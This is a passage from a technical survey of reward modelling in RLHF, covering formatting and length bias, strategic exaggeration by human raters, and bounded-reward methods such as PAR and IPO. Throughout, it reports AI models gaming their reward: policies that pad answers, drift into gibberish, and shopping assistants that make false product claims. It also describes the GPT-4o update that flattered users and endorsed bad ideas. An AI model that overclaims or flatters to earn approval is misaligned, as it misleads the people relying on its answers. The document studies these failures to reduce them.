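The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence, s, equals the true confidence, p, where it comes to p². The model therefore earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. The paper calls the failure of such incentives "confidence reward hacking" and reports that it can occur on practical datasets. This kind of reward needs an answer key, which most requests for advice or explanation don't have.

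### Bold text, lists and emojis

Formatting is less closely related to overclaiming, since bold text can emphasise a modest claim as easily as an inflated one. But it is easy to control, so it shows clearly how a small preference spreads. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) took a preference dataset and removed every example containing the format they were studying. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one was the same text without it. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs that differed only in format. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the reward model preferred the formatted version.

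| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |

The added biased pairs created a strong preference even though they made up less than 1% of all pairs, because few unbiased examples of the format were left to offset them. These results are win rates, so they don't show how many points the bold version won by.

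Zhang and colleagues tested existing models for a bias towards emojis. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emojis 87 percent of the time, while one public reward model preferred it 15 percent of the time. For exclamation marks, the figures were 81 and 29 percent. So preference training doesn't inherently produce a bias towards emphatic style. Whether a reward model favors or disfavors that style depends on whose choices it learned from.

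Policies trained against the biased reward models used more bold text and lists. The effect was stronger when the policy kept producing new answers for the reward model to score than when it trained once on a fixed set, probably because it could find and repeat whatever scored well. Even training against the reward model with no added pairs increased both formats in a chatbot that already used them often. This matches the earlier result that training most easily amplifies features that already vary across the starting model's answers.

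### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case in a public product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that the chatbot flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

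This is good evidence that users' approval can push a deployed model towards flattery, as the covariance condition of Shapira and colleagues would predict if flattering answers earn more approval. A thumbs-up doesn't record how much a user liked the answer, so this is poor evidence about rewarding the size of a preference. The size of the scores may still have mattered, because when developers add two rewards together, the one whose scores vary more has more influence on training, so a new reward can outweigh an old one. OpenAI didn't publish the rewards' weights or test each change separately, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed.

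### Tastes amplified, with or without strength labels

All of these studies produced their effects without training on how much better one answer was than another, so strength labels aren't necessary for overclaiming. The shopping assistants learned to make false claims from plain choices between two conversations. Zhang and colleagues had ratings for their answers but used them only to discard pairs with close ratings before training on which answer won.

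Strength labels could still make overclaiming worse, since they amplify whatever correlates with strong grades. A customer who believes a false claim about a television may well call that answer "much better", while one who has seen the table might call it "much worse". The effect of the labels may therefore depend mostly on how much the rater can check. Anthropic's clamping experiment comes closest to testing this, but nobody in these studies trained two otherwise identical models, with and without strength labels, and counted the false claims.

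## Do raters have a reason to exaggerate?

The simulated shoppers and ChatGPT users in the last section rewarded overclaiming because they liked what they read, not because they were trying to steer the model. A rater who does want to steer it may gain by reporting a stronger preference than they hold, depending on how the developers combine raters' reports.

### Averages and medians

Suppose three raters compare answers A and B on a scale from −3 (B is much better) to +3 (A is much better). Two think A is slightly better (+1), and the third thinks B is slightly better (−1).

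| Third rater's report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (honest) | +0.33 | +1 |
| −3 (exaggerated) | −0.33 | +1 |

If the developers train on the mean, the third rater reverses the result by overstating a mild preference. The median is the middle report, so it stays at +1 however low a score the third rater reports.

The other two raters can retaliate by reporting +3. The mean is then (3 + 3 − 3) / 3 = +1, and no rater can get a better result by changing only their own report. The outcome matches the median of the honest reports, but every label is now "much better", so the developers can no longer learn the strength of the preferences from the grades.

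A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the median is strategyproof when each rater only wants the result to be as close as possible to their own view. But the median treats an honest −3 exactly like an exaggerated one. If the third rater marked B "much better" because A contained a dangerous dosage, the median would still favour A.

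Most preference datasets have only one rater per pair, so there is nothing to average. But the reward model still combines different raters' labels across similar pairs, and the loss determines how much an overstatement counts. Suppose the three labels above all apply to pairs that the reward model can't tell apart. With the scaled loss, the third rater's exaggeration moves A from 0.69 points ahead to 0.41 behind. With the margin loss, A's lead shrinks only from 1.2 to 1.0. The plain loss ignores the grade, so the exaggeration has no effect.

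People exaggerate when their votes are averaged and they can see that exaggerating helps them get the result they want. In *Mean versus median voting in multi-dimensional budget allocation problems. A laboratory experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had participants vote on how to divide a fixed budget among public projects. Theory predicts extreme votes when the outcome is the mean of the proposals, and participants cast such votes when the best strategy was easy to identify. A rater grading chatbot answers would find it much harder to work out how a single grade affects the finished model.

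### Misreporting with plain labels

Collecting only wins and losses doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters differ in ways the data don't record, standard preference learning implicitly combines their choices by Borda count. Under this rule, an answer earns a point each time a voter ranks it above another answer. For example, B beats A by 8 points to 7 if two raters rank three answers A, B, C and three raters rank them B, A, C. But if the two who prefer A falsely rank C above B, B falls to 6 points and A wins.

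Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their model, each of k raters labels n fixed comparisons with a plain win or loss. A rater's preferences are a list of weights on known features of an answer, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. A strategic rater picks a false set of weights and labels every comparison as if those weights were real. Inflating the weights makes the rater choose more consistently, so a rater can overstate a preference even though the labels don't record its strength. Each rater wants the final policy to score well on their own true weights, while the developers want the highest average benefit across raters.

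The proof that existing methods can be manipulated uses two raters and two answers with two features, called brevity and warmth here. Rater 1 cares only about brevity, and rater 2 cares only about warmth.

| | Brevity | Warmth | Total benefit | Total if rater 1 claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When raters report honestly, a method that maximises total benefit picks A, which gives rater 1 a benefit of 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as rater 2 likes it, the two reports cancel out, the method picks B, and rater 1 gets 0.75. In a similar example, the same lie also works against a method that maximises the benefit of the worst-off rater, because it makes rater 1 seem to get nothing from A.

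A single rater can also do almost unlimited harm in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues imagine two answers. Every rater but one values the first. The second is nearly worthless to everyone, though it has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. The remaining rater gets a tiny benefit from the second answer and claims to care about the irrelevant feature as strongly as the model allows. The method then picks the second answer.

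This example relies on a very large exaggeration. The honest raters' preferences are so mild that together they only equal the strongest preference one person may report. With 100 honest raters, each preference would be a hundredth of the maximum. On a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", with weights of 1 to 3, a rater can at most triple their influence on a pair by exaggerating. The proof is a good reason to limit how much weight one person can have, but it isn't a good way to estimate the damage that three-grade labels would allow.

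### The cost of a strategyproof method

The paper also proves that with k raters, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible benefit. The argument builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If at least three options can win, the only deterministic strategyproof voting rule is to follow one particular voter. Suppose that voter's favourite answer is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, while their second choice is worth nearly 1 to everyone. Following the voter then yields a total of about 1 when nearly k was available. Disagreements this lopsided are probably not typical, so most of the loss may never arise in practice.

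To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption, which is that a policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first estimates each rater's weights separately and puts a margin of error around each estimate. For every feature it takes the median weight across raters. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. If the developers knew the reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by lying. With limited data, the most a rater can gain is roughly proportional to

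κ · √(d / n)

where d is the number of features and κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover fewer of the kinds of answer a policy could give. Other things equal, four times as many comparisons per rater halve this limit.

The method's guaranteed shortfall from the best policy has two parts, which grow roughly as

√(d / k) and k · √(d / n)

The first part comes from using the median when the goal is the average. The second comes from errors in the estimated weights. The factor k applies even when all the raters want the same thing. If the developers double the number of raters, each rater has to label four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, which means eight times as many labels in total.

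The paper concludes that the first part disappears as the number of raters grows, but this is true only if the population's median and mean are equal. Suppose two thirds of people hold a view of +1 and one third sincerely hold −3. The mean is −0.33 and the median is +1, however many raters the developers hire. The shortfall therefore remains when a minority cares much more than the majority, which is when strength of preference matters most.

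The independence assumption also fits language poorly, because adding detail usually adds length, and removing hedges changes how certain an answer sounds. Modern reward models aren't simple weighted sums of known features either, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave other kinds of reward to future work. Their paper clearly explains the trade-off between honesty and performance, but it doesn't yet offer a method that a developer could apply directly to a chatbot.

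### Reports that someone can check later

Developers have more options when they eventually learn the right answer. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation service whose users compare two descriptions of traffic. Each user reports a probability that the first is right, and road sensors later show which one was. The service gives more weight to users whose reports were accurate, and users want as much weight as possible.

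Some natural weighting rules reward exaggeration. In one of the paper's examples, a user gets a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A user who is 60 percent sure and says so has an expected weight of 0.3. Claiming to be 80 percent sure raises this to 0.6.

Hedge, a common learning rule, has a subtler version of the same flaw. It multiplies a user's weight by e^(−ηE), where E is the squared error of the report and η is a learning rate. With η at 1, a user who is 60 percent sure gets the highest expected weight in the next round by reporting about 68 percent. Hao and Duan instead multiply the weight by 1 − αE, where α is a small constant. The expected weight then depends only on the expected squared error, which is lowest when the user reports their true belief. They also prove that the median can do worse than the most accurate user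 indefinitely, because it never gives more weight to users who have been accurate.

No independent measurement can show whether an explanation is "much better" or only "slightly better". One possible substitute is to pay raters according to how their reports relate to other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes peer-prediction schemes of this kind, which use payments to encourage honest answers when nobody can observe the truth. These schemes would still depend on raters caring more about the payment than about the policy.

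### Noise, habit and strategy

An extreme label is weak evidence that a rater is exaggerating on purpose, because labels can vary without any such motive. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that people often interpret the same question differently, or form a preference on the spot from cues in front of them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer only 68 percent of the time, and "slightly better" labels were less consistent than the others.

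People also use scales differently. One rater may mark every clear win "much better", while another saves that grade for cases where the other answer is terrible. Developers can correct for this by comparing each grade with the same rater's other grades. That won't detect someone who grades normally on most topics but always marks an answer "much better" when it criticises a particular company. Overstatement that consistently favours one side would be evidence that a rater is exaggerating strategically, especially if it appears only when the rater knows how the developers will use the grades.

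Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset shows how developers handle disagreement between raters without deciding what caused it. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. They discarded the 10 percent of pairs on which those three grades spanned more than two points. In their example, grades of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would discard the pair. They also discarded the 22 percent of pairs whose average rounded to zero.

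The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On this scale, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Labels included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All raw grades | 0.489 |
| Three most similar grades, without widely spread pairs | 0.843 |
| Same, without pairs averaging zero | 0.878 |

Much of this rise is automatic, because removing the grades that disagree most increases agreement among the rest whether or not the removed grades were wrong. If four raters mark one answer slightly better and a pharmacist marks the other much better because the first gives a wrong dosage, the rule drops the pharmacist's grade.

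The rule offers some protection against strategic raters, although Wang and colleagues designed it to deal with outliers. When three people grade a pair, a single dissenter can get the pair removed without exaggerating, so the dissenter gains nothing by doing so. But a rater who agrees with the majority can still increase a pair's weight by exaggerating. Grades of 1, 1 and 1 average 1, but if one rater reports 3 instead, the average is 1.67, which rounds to 2. The spread is two points, so the pair stays in the dataset, and with the scaled loss it counts twice as much.

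### Who would bother?

Most paid raters have little reason to care how the finished policy behaves, since they may never use it. They also usually can't see how developers turn grades into scores. Conitzer and colleagues note that uncertainty about other voters or about the voting rule can weaken the incentive to manipulate, though they warn against relying on this ignorance for security.

Paid raters have a different, financial motive. Hao and Duan cite evidence that a substantial number of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, have made false claims about their background or experience to qualify for better-paid work. A rater whose pay depends on agreeing with other raters has a reason to guess the majority's view, which could lead to cautious grades instead of extreme ones.

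Users with political aims, interest groups, and companies that want a chatbot to favour their products have more to gain from exaggerating. Their influence depends on how much of the data they supply. Suppose everyone else marks every preference "slightly better", and the scaled loss gives "much better" three times the weight. Someone who supplies 1 percent of the labels can raise their share of the total weight to 2.9 percent by always choosing "much better". A group that supplies 20 percent can raise its share to 43 percent. Exaggeration is therefore a bigger concern for a small dataset that a customer labels for its own chatbot than for one with a million comparisons from hired raters. On an open website, an interest group might find it easier to create more accounts than to overstate its grades.

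None of these studies documents raters deliberately overstating preference strength to influence a language model. The closest real-world case that Hao and Duan offer is the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who overstate the chance of rain. Hao and Duan describe this as a way to gain influence over a combined forecast, but forecasters might also do it because people complain more about unexpected rain than unexpected sunshine. Such overstatement by raters would be hard to detect, because developers see only the grade a rater gave, not the one the rater believed. For hired raters, ordinary inconsistency is probably the larger problem, since answers changed in about a third of the repeated comparisons even though no one had a reason to lie.

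## Can the reward be bounded so that a bigger win earns little more?

An overstated preference affects the policy only through the reward that training computes from the reward model's scores, so developers can change how that reward is computed and leave the reward model alone. If they replace each score with a value that rises with the score but levels off at the top, the ranking of answers stays the same, and a huge lead brings little more reward than a comfortable one.

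### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a reward of this kind called Preference As Reward, or PAR. For each prompt, the starting model writes M comparison answers, and the reward model scores them along with the policy's answer. The policy then earns

(1/M) · Σ σ(r − rₘ)

where r is the score of the policy's answer and rₘ is the score of the m-th comparison answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each term is the predicted chance that the policy's answer beats one comparison answer. The reward is the average of these win probabilities, so it can't exceed 1.

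Suppose the policy's answer scores 4 and three comparison answers score 3, 1 and −2. The last column shows what happens if the policy raises its score to 7.

| Score gap at first | Win probability | Win probability after 3 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |
| Average (the PAR reward) | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The raw score rises by 3 points, but the PAR reward rises by only 0.10. In the earlier example of two styles, PAR would favour the plain one, which wins more often.

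The subtraction matters because scores have no fixed zero. If a reward model scores every answer to a prompt near 8, the logistic function alone would turn all those scores into rewards of about 1, and the policy would learn almost nothing from that prompt. Fu and colleagues found that the logistic function without subtraction did much worse than PAR. Using one comparison answer worked about as well as using their default of ten.

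The shape of the curve mattered too. The researchers tried another bounded function of the same score gap that rises slowly at first and then speeds up. The policy learned more slowly at the start and still hacked the reward later, so a ceiling doesn't help much if the reward rises fastest just below it.

### What PAR prevented

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, on about 33,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF. They then used DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to judge how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's.

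When the raw score was the reward, it kept rising, but the win rate began to fall once the score passed about 6. Capping the score at a fixed value such as 5 reduced the problem, and so did raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1. The researchers also converted the scores into predicted win probabilities and compared them with the judge's verdicts. The two agreed fairly well up to a predicted probability of about 0.8, above which the real win rate dropped sharply.

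For a single pair, that threshold, a win probability of 0.8, corresponds to a lead of only 1.4 points, where PAR's reward still rises 64 percent as fast as it does at a tie. The comparison is rough, because the 0.8 probably averages over prompts with larger and smaller leads. But it suggests that the logistic curve weakens the policy's incentive to raise its score without removing it where the scores become unreliable. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to choose the bound or how quickly the reward should approach it.

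They compared PAR with several other ways of reshaping the score. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions for chatbots, after one pass through the training data. The win rate is length-adjusted and measured against the starting model. In the table, μ and s are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores.

| Method | Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
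| Starting model | none | 50.0% | 899 |
| Plain PPO | r | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardising | (r − μ) / s | 0.0% | 3,183 |
| Clipping | r, kept between μ − s and μ + s | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Min-max scaling | (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid | log σ(r − reference score) | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| PAR | average of σ(r − rₘ) | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Clipping may have failed because its limits move with the running mean of the scores. As the policy's scores rise, the upper limit rises too, which would also explain why a fixed cap worked better.

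A win rate near zero means that training broke the policy. One plain-PPO policy, asked for presentation slides on microchips in aerospace, produced a string of grand phrases such as "celestial gardens". Another, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, praised the beaches and resorts but never compared the prices. The second answer resembles the empty rhetoric of the overselling shopping assistants, but the first is gibberish. These experiments therefore show more about preventing collapse than about preventing overstatement.

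PAR's advantage also depends on when training stops. When the researchers picked each method's best version from the whole run, clipping scored 70.6 percent, plain PPO 70.5 and the log-sigmoid 72.2. They state that PAR doesn't improve peak performance. A developer who tests the policy often and stops in time could do about as well without PAR, though PAR gives them longer to notice a problem. PAR's win rate held up in a second pass through the data, while min-max scaling's declined.

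According to the abstract, PAR beat its competitors by at least five percentage points on this benchmark, but in the table its lead over min-max scaling is 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment.

Min-max scaling is linear, so a lead of 6 points still earns twice as much as a lead of 3. Its success therefore suggests that some of PAR's benefit comes from shrinking all rewards relative to the KL penalty, the same confound that made Anthropic's clamped labels hard to interpret. Even at a tie, where PAR's curve is steepest, an extra point of score adds only 0.25 to the reward. Plain PPO with the heavier KL penalty partly controls for this shrinking. It reached similar raw scores to PAR but had a lower win rate, so the levelling-off probably helps as well.

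Bounding the reward may also help because PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the rewards, and large rewards make its predictions unstable. On a second dataset, Fu and colleagues tried Gemma2-2B with advantage actor-critic, a simpler algorithm that also has a critic. The win rate fell to 40 percent with raw scores but stayed near 74 percent with PAR.

PAR made less difference with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic and already rescales the scores within each group. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 percent with raw scores and ended near 62 percent with PAR, so PAR reduced the reward hacking but didn't stop it. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate ended slightly higher with raw scores, at 84 percent, than with PAR, at 81 percent.

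### Steep below the reference, flat above it

A curve proposed a year earlier levels off only at the top. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer "good" if it would beat a reference answer to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. They want a policy that writes each answer with a probability proportional to

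π₀(y | x) · P(good)^(1/β)

At β = 1, this is what remains of the starting model's answers after throwing out the ones that aren't good. As shown earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies π₀ by exp(reward/β). The two expressions match if the reward is

log P(good) = log σ(r − r_ref)

The paper compares an answer that beats the reference 99 percent of the time with one that beats it 99.9 percent of the time. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the difference. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds in favour of the second answer by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid reward multiplies them by 1.01.

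Below the reference, the log-sigmoid and PAR behave very differently. The table shows how much reward an extra point of score earns.

| Lead over the reference | Raw score | PAR | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The log-sigmoid gives almost full credit for improving a bad answer and very little for improving an excellent one. PAR gives little credit in either case. Its low credit for improving bad answers matters less at the start of training, because the policy begins as a copy of the model that writes the comparison answers, and its own answers are seldom much worse than those.

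Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid with a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was an estimate of the score that 85 percent of the starting model's answers to the prompt would fall below. Policies trained on the transformed reward beat those trained on raw scores at every distance from the starting model, according to two separate judges. Their answers also received fewer very high and very low scores than those of raw-score policies at a similar distance.

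The researchers then counted two habits that reward models tend to score highly, writing answers as lists and telling users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. Policies trained on raw scores often did both, and the transformation made both much less common. These habits are closer to exaggeration than the collapse in the PAR experiments, because a list or a referral is useful in moderation. The count was crude, though. The researchers identified referrals by words such as "therapist" and "lawyer", so they couldn't separate sensible referrals from reflexive ones.

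Neither half of the transformation worked alone. Subtracting the reference score without applying the curve changed nothing, because it lowers the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Applying the curve with the reference fixed at zero made the policy worse, because zero may be far too high for some prompts and far too low for others.

The log-sigmoid did less well in the PAR comparison, where its policy peaked at the win rate quoted above but ended below the starting model. Each team tested its own proposal, with different models and references, so neither result settles which curve is better.

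### A limit on how far each pair can push

Identity Preference Optimisation, or IPO, applies the bound without a reward model. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a general objective in which the policy maximises the average of

Ψ(P(y beats y′))

minus a KL penalty with weight τ. Here y is the policy's answer, y′ is a comparison answer, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, ordinary RLHF corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), which grows without limit as q approaches 1. Raising a win probability from 99 to 99.9 percent then counts as much as raising it from 50 to 91 percent.

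IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, so the policy maximises its win rate minus the penalty. PAR is very similar, but it uses the reward model's predictions instead of people's actual choices.

The unlimited version is especially a problem for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. If one answer wins every recorded comparison, its log-odds are infinite, and the best policy gives the losing answer zero probability, however large the KL penalty. This is common in small samples. If 80 percent of people prefer A to B, three raters will all choose A about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is less affected in practice because the reward model doesn't fit its labels perfectly, so its score gaps stay finite.

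For a preferred answer y and a rejected answer y′, let

h = log( π(y) / π(y′) ) − log( π₀(y) / π₀(y′) )

which measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. IPO's loss counts each pair in both orders. The contribution of a pair with one label is

(h − 1/τ)² + h²

and this is smallest at h = 1/(2τ). With τ at 0.1, the target is 5, so training multiplies the odds by about 148 and pushes back if they go further. When a share p of raters prefer y, the target for the pair becomes (p − ½)/τ. A 75 percent majority therefore justifies half the shift that a unanimous one does.

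Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on toy problems with a few fixed options. These problems are enough to illustrate the odds growing without limit, but they can't show whether a chatbot trained with IPO would make fewer inflated claims.

### Competing with the rest of the group

For open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer, developers still use preference reward models, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as a standard way to train on rewards. Because GRPO already works on groups of answers to the same prompt, developers can bound the reward by replacing each answer's score with the share of the other answers in its group that it beats:

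wᵢ = (number of other answers with a lower score) / (K − 1)

where K is the size of the group. Scores of 0, 1 and 10 become rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, exactly as scores of 0, 1 and 2 would. This removes the bonus for a big win, which GRPO's ordinary rescaling often preserves.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) tested this conversion on image generation. Training on raw scores made the pictures drift towards a dark style. The drift shrank substantially when the researchers kept the same reward model but converted its scores into win rates within each group. Only the form of the reward changed, so this is good evidence that chasing high scores caused much of the drift. The result concerns a visual style, though, and language models may respond differently.

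Counting wins gives an answer as much credit for beating another by 0.01 points as by 10, which PAR's smoother curve avoids. If a policy writes eight equally good answers and the reward model slightly favours length, counting wins gives the longest the full reward and the shortest nothing. Developers can reduce this effect by averaging σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) over the other answers, which gives each answer in a near-tie about half a win.

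Even with a bound, the incentive to exaggerate persists when answers are compared within a group. PAR compares the policy with the starting model, so further gains add less reward as the policy pulls ahead. In a group, the policy's answers are compared with each other. If they all become more emphatic, the average gap stays at zero and extra emphasis adds as much reward as before. Only the KL penalty, or a reward model that stops favouring emphasis, would end the drift.

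The average reward can't show this either, because the win rates in a group always average one half. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO gives a win-rate term K/(K − 1) times the weight it would have without the comparison to the group's average, where K is the group size. The factor is 2 in groups of two and 1.14 in groups of eight. When developers add win rates to another reward, such as one for factual accuracy, changing the group size therefore shifts the balance between the two.

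### Restraining the reward model

All these methods take the labels or the scores as given. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead intervene while the reward model is being trained. They argue that the Bradley-Terry loss makes the model's internal representations vary too much in size from one answer to another, which produces extreme scores and makes the model less reliable on unfamiliar data.

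Hong and colleagues' remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty that pulls the scores in each training batch towards a total of zero. A total of zero doesn't by itself rule out extreme scores, since +10 and −10 cancel, so the case for the method depends on test results. They report better accuracy than with the plain loss on new prompts, on answers from unfamiliar models, and on both together. When they trained a policy against the improved reward models, its answers became 40 percent shorter and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7 percent.

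That result is encouraging for length, and it may have a different cause from PAR's. Regularisation changes what the reward model learns, so it can change which answer scores higher as well as by how much. Restraining scores during training doesn't reliably work. Fu and colleagues also added a penalty on the square of each score to the reward model's loss, and the resulting policy collapsed just as plain PPO's did.

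### A dangerous error and a clumsy sentence

One objection to bounding the reward is that some wins are much bigger than others. Suppose an answer with a dangerous dosage scores 6 points below the reference, and correcting the dosage brings it level. Suppose also that polishing the prose of an answer that is already level raises its score by 3 points.

| Improvement | Raw score | PAR | Log-sigmoid |
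|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the dosage (−6 to 0) | 6 | 0.50 | 5.3 |
| Polish the prose (0 to 3) | 3 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

PAR rewards polishing an answer almost as much as correcting it. IPO has the same weakness because its target depends on how many raters preferred an answer, not on how much the difference mattered.

Defenders of bounded rewards can reply that the raw scores didn't measure importance either, since correcting an obvious spelling mistake can produce as wide a gap as correcting a dangerous dosage. Flattening the top of the curve therefore discards little information about importance, and estimates of the gap are least reliable there.

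Another reply is that the log-sigmoid rewards the correction more than eight times as much as the polish. Developers can also score safety separately. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues show that adding log-sigmoid rewards for two qualities favours answers that are good on both, provided the two judgements are independent. They compare an answer that beats its reference 90 percent of the time on both qualities with one that does so 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. Raw scores give both answers the same total, but the transformed rewards favour the balanced one by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1, so a large win on helpfulness can't make up for mediocre safety.

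These replies work if the reward model gives the dangerous answer a low score. They are weaker when a developer has trustworthy measurements of how much each improvement matters, because a bounded reward would discard some of that information.

### Close comparisons

Bounding the reward helps least when a biased feature decides close comparisons. In the earlier example of length, a slight bias lengthened the average answer by 50 words. PAR shrinks the reward for small differences to about a quarter, so the predicted growth falls to about 12 words. But it shrinks the reward for small improvements in quality by the same factor. If the developers cut the KL penalty to a quarter to restore those improvements, the average answer again grows by 50 words. In the PAR experiment, the final policy's answers were still 34 percent longer than the starting model's, although some of the added length may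 have been useful.

Overclaiming can raise the reward even more. Suppose a shopping assistant admits that a television lacks the feature a customer wants, and its answer scores 1 point below the comparison answer. If the assistant falsely claims the feature, its answer scores 1 point above. The lie raises the PAR reward from 0.27 to 0.73, an increase of nearly half the maximum reward, because it turns a narrow loss into a narrow win. A different curve could reduce this gain, but as long as the reward still rises with the score, the false answer will get a higher reward than the honest one.

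## Can length and style be removed from the score?

A bounded reward still favours the longer of two equally good answers if the reward model does. Developers can instead try to remove the effect of length, or of another surface feature, on the score when choosing preference pairs, training the reward model, scoring answers, or turning scores into rewards for the policy.

### Balanced data and a separate score for length

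In length balancing, developers discard preference pairs until length alone no longer predicts which answer won. When Singhal and colleagues did this on WebGPT, the resulting reward model could predict hardly anything. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee instead add pairs, using generated answers designed to separate content from wordiness.

ODIN, a design published by Chen, Zhu and colleagues in 2024, keeps all the data and gives length its own score. The reward model has two final layers, or heads, that take the same internal representation as input. One head outputs a quality score q and the other a length score l. After training the reward model, the developers discard the length head and train the policy on q alone.

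Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, use a similar pair of heads and keep them apart with an extra loss:

|ρ(q, L)| − ρ(l, L)

The loss is lowest when, across a batch of answers, the quality score is uncorrelated with length in tokens and the length score is perfectly correlated with length. Another term pushes the heads that produce these scores to use different directions in the representation. Sometimes the better answers in a batch really are longer, and the loss then penalizes the quality head for scoring them correctly.

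Bu and colleagues compared these methods on WebGPT, using a reward model built on Vicuna-7B, a small chat model.

| Training method | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors when raters chose the longer answer | Errors when raters chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45.1% | 39.1% |
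| Adaptive (ALBM) | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the errors on pairs in which raters chose the longer answer. The paper calls these pairs "length-sensitive" and describes them as prompts for which people want longer answers, but according to its appendix, the researchers sorted the pairs only by which answer won, not by what the prompt needed. A rater may have chosen a longer answer because it was correct. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors in this group and get every pair in the other group wrong, so removing a preference for length will usually raise the error rate in this group and lower it in the other.

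The loss of three or four points in overall accuracy is better evidence that the corrections did some harm. But accuracy here means agreement with raters, who may themselves have favoured length too much, so some of the loss may come from the reward model no longer copying their bias.

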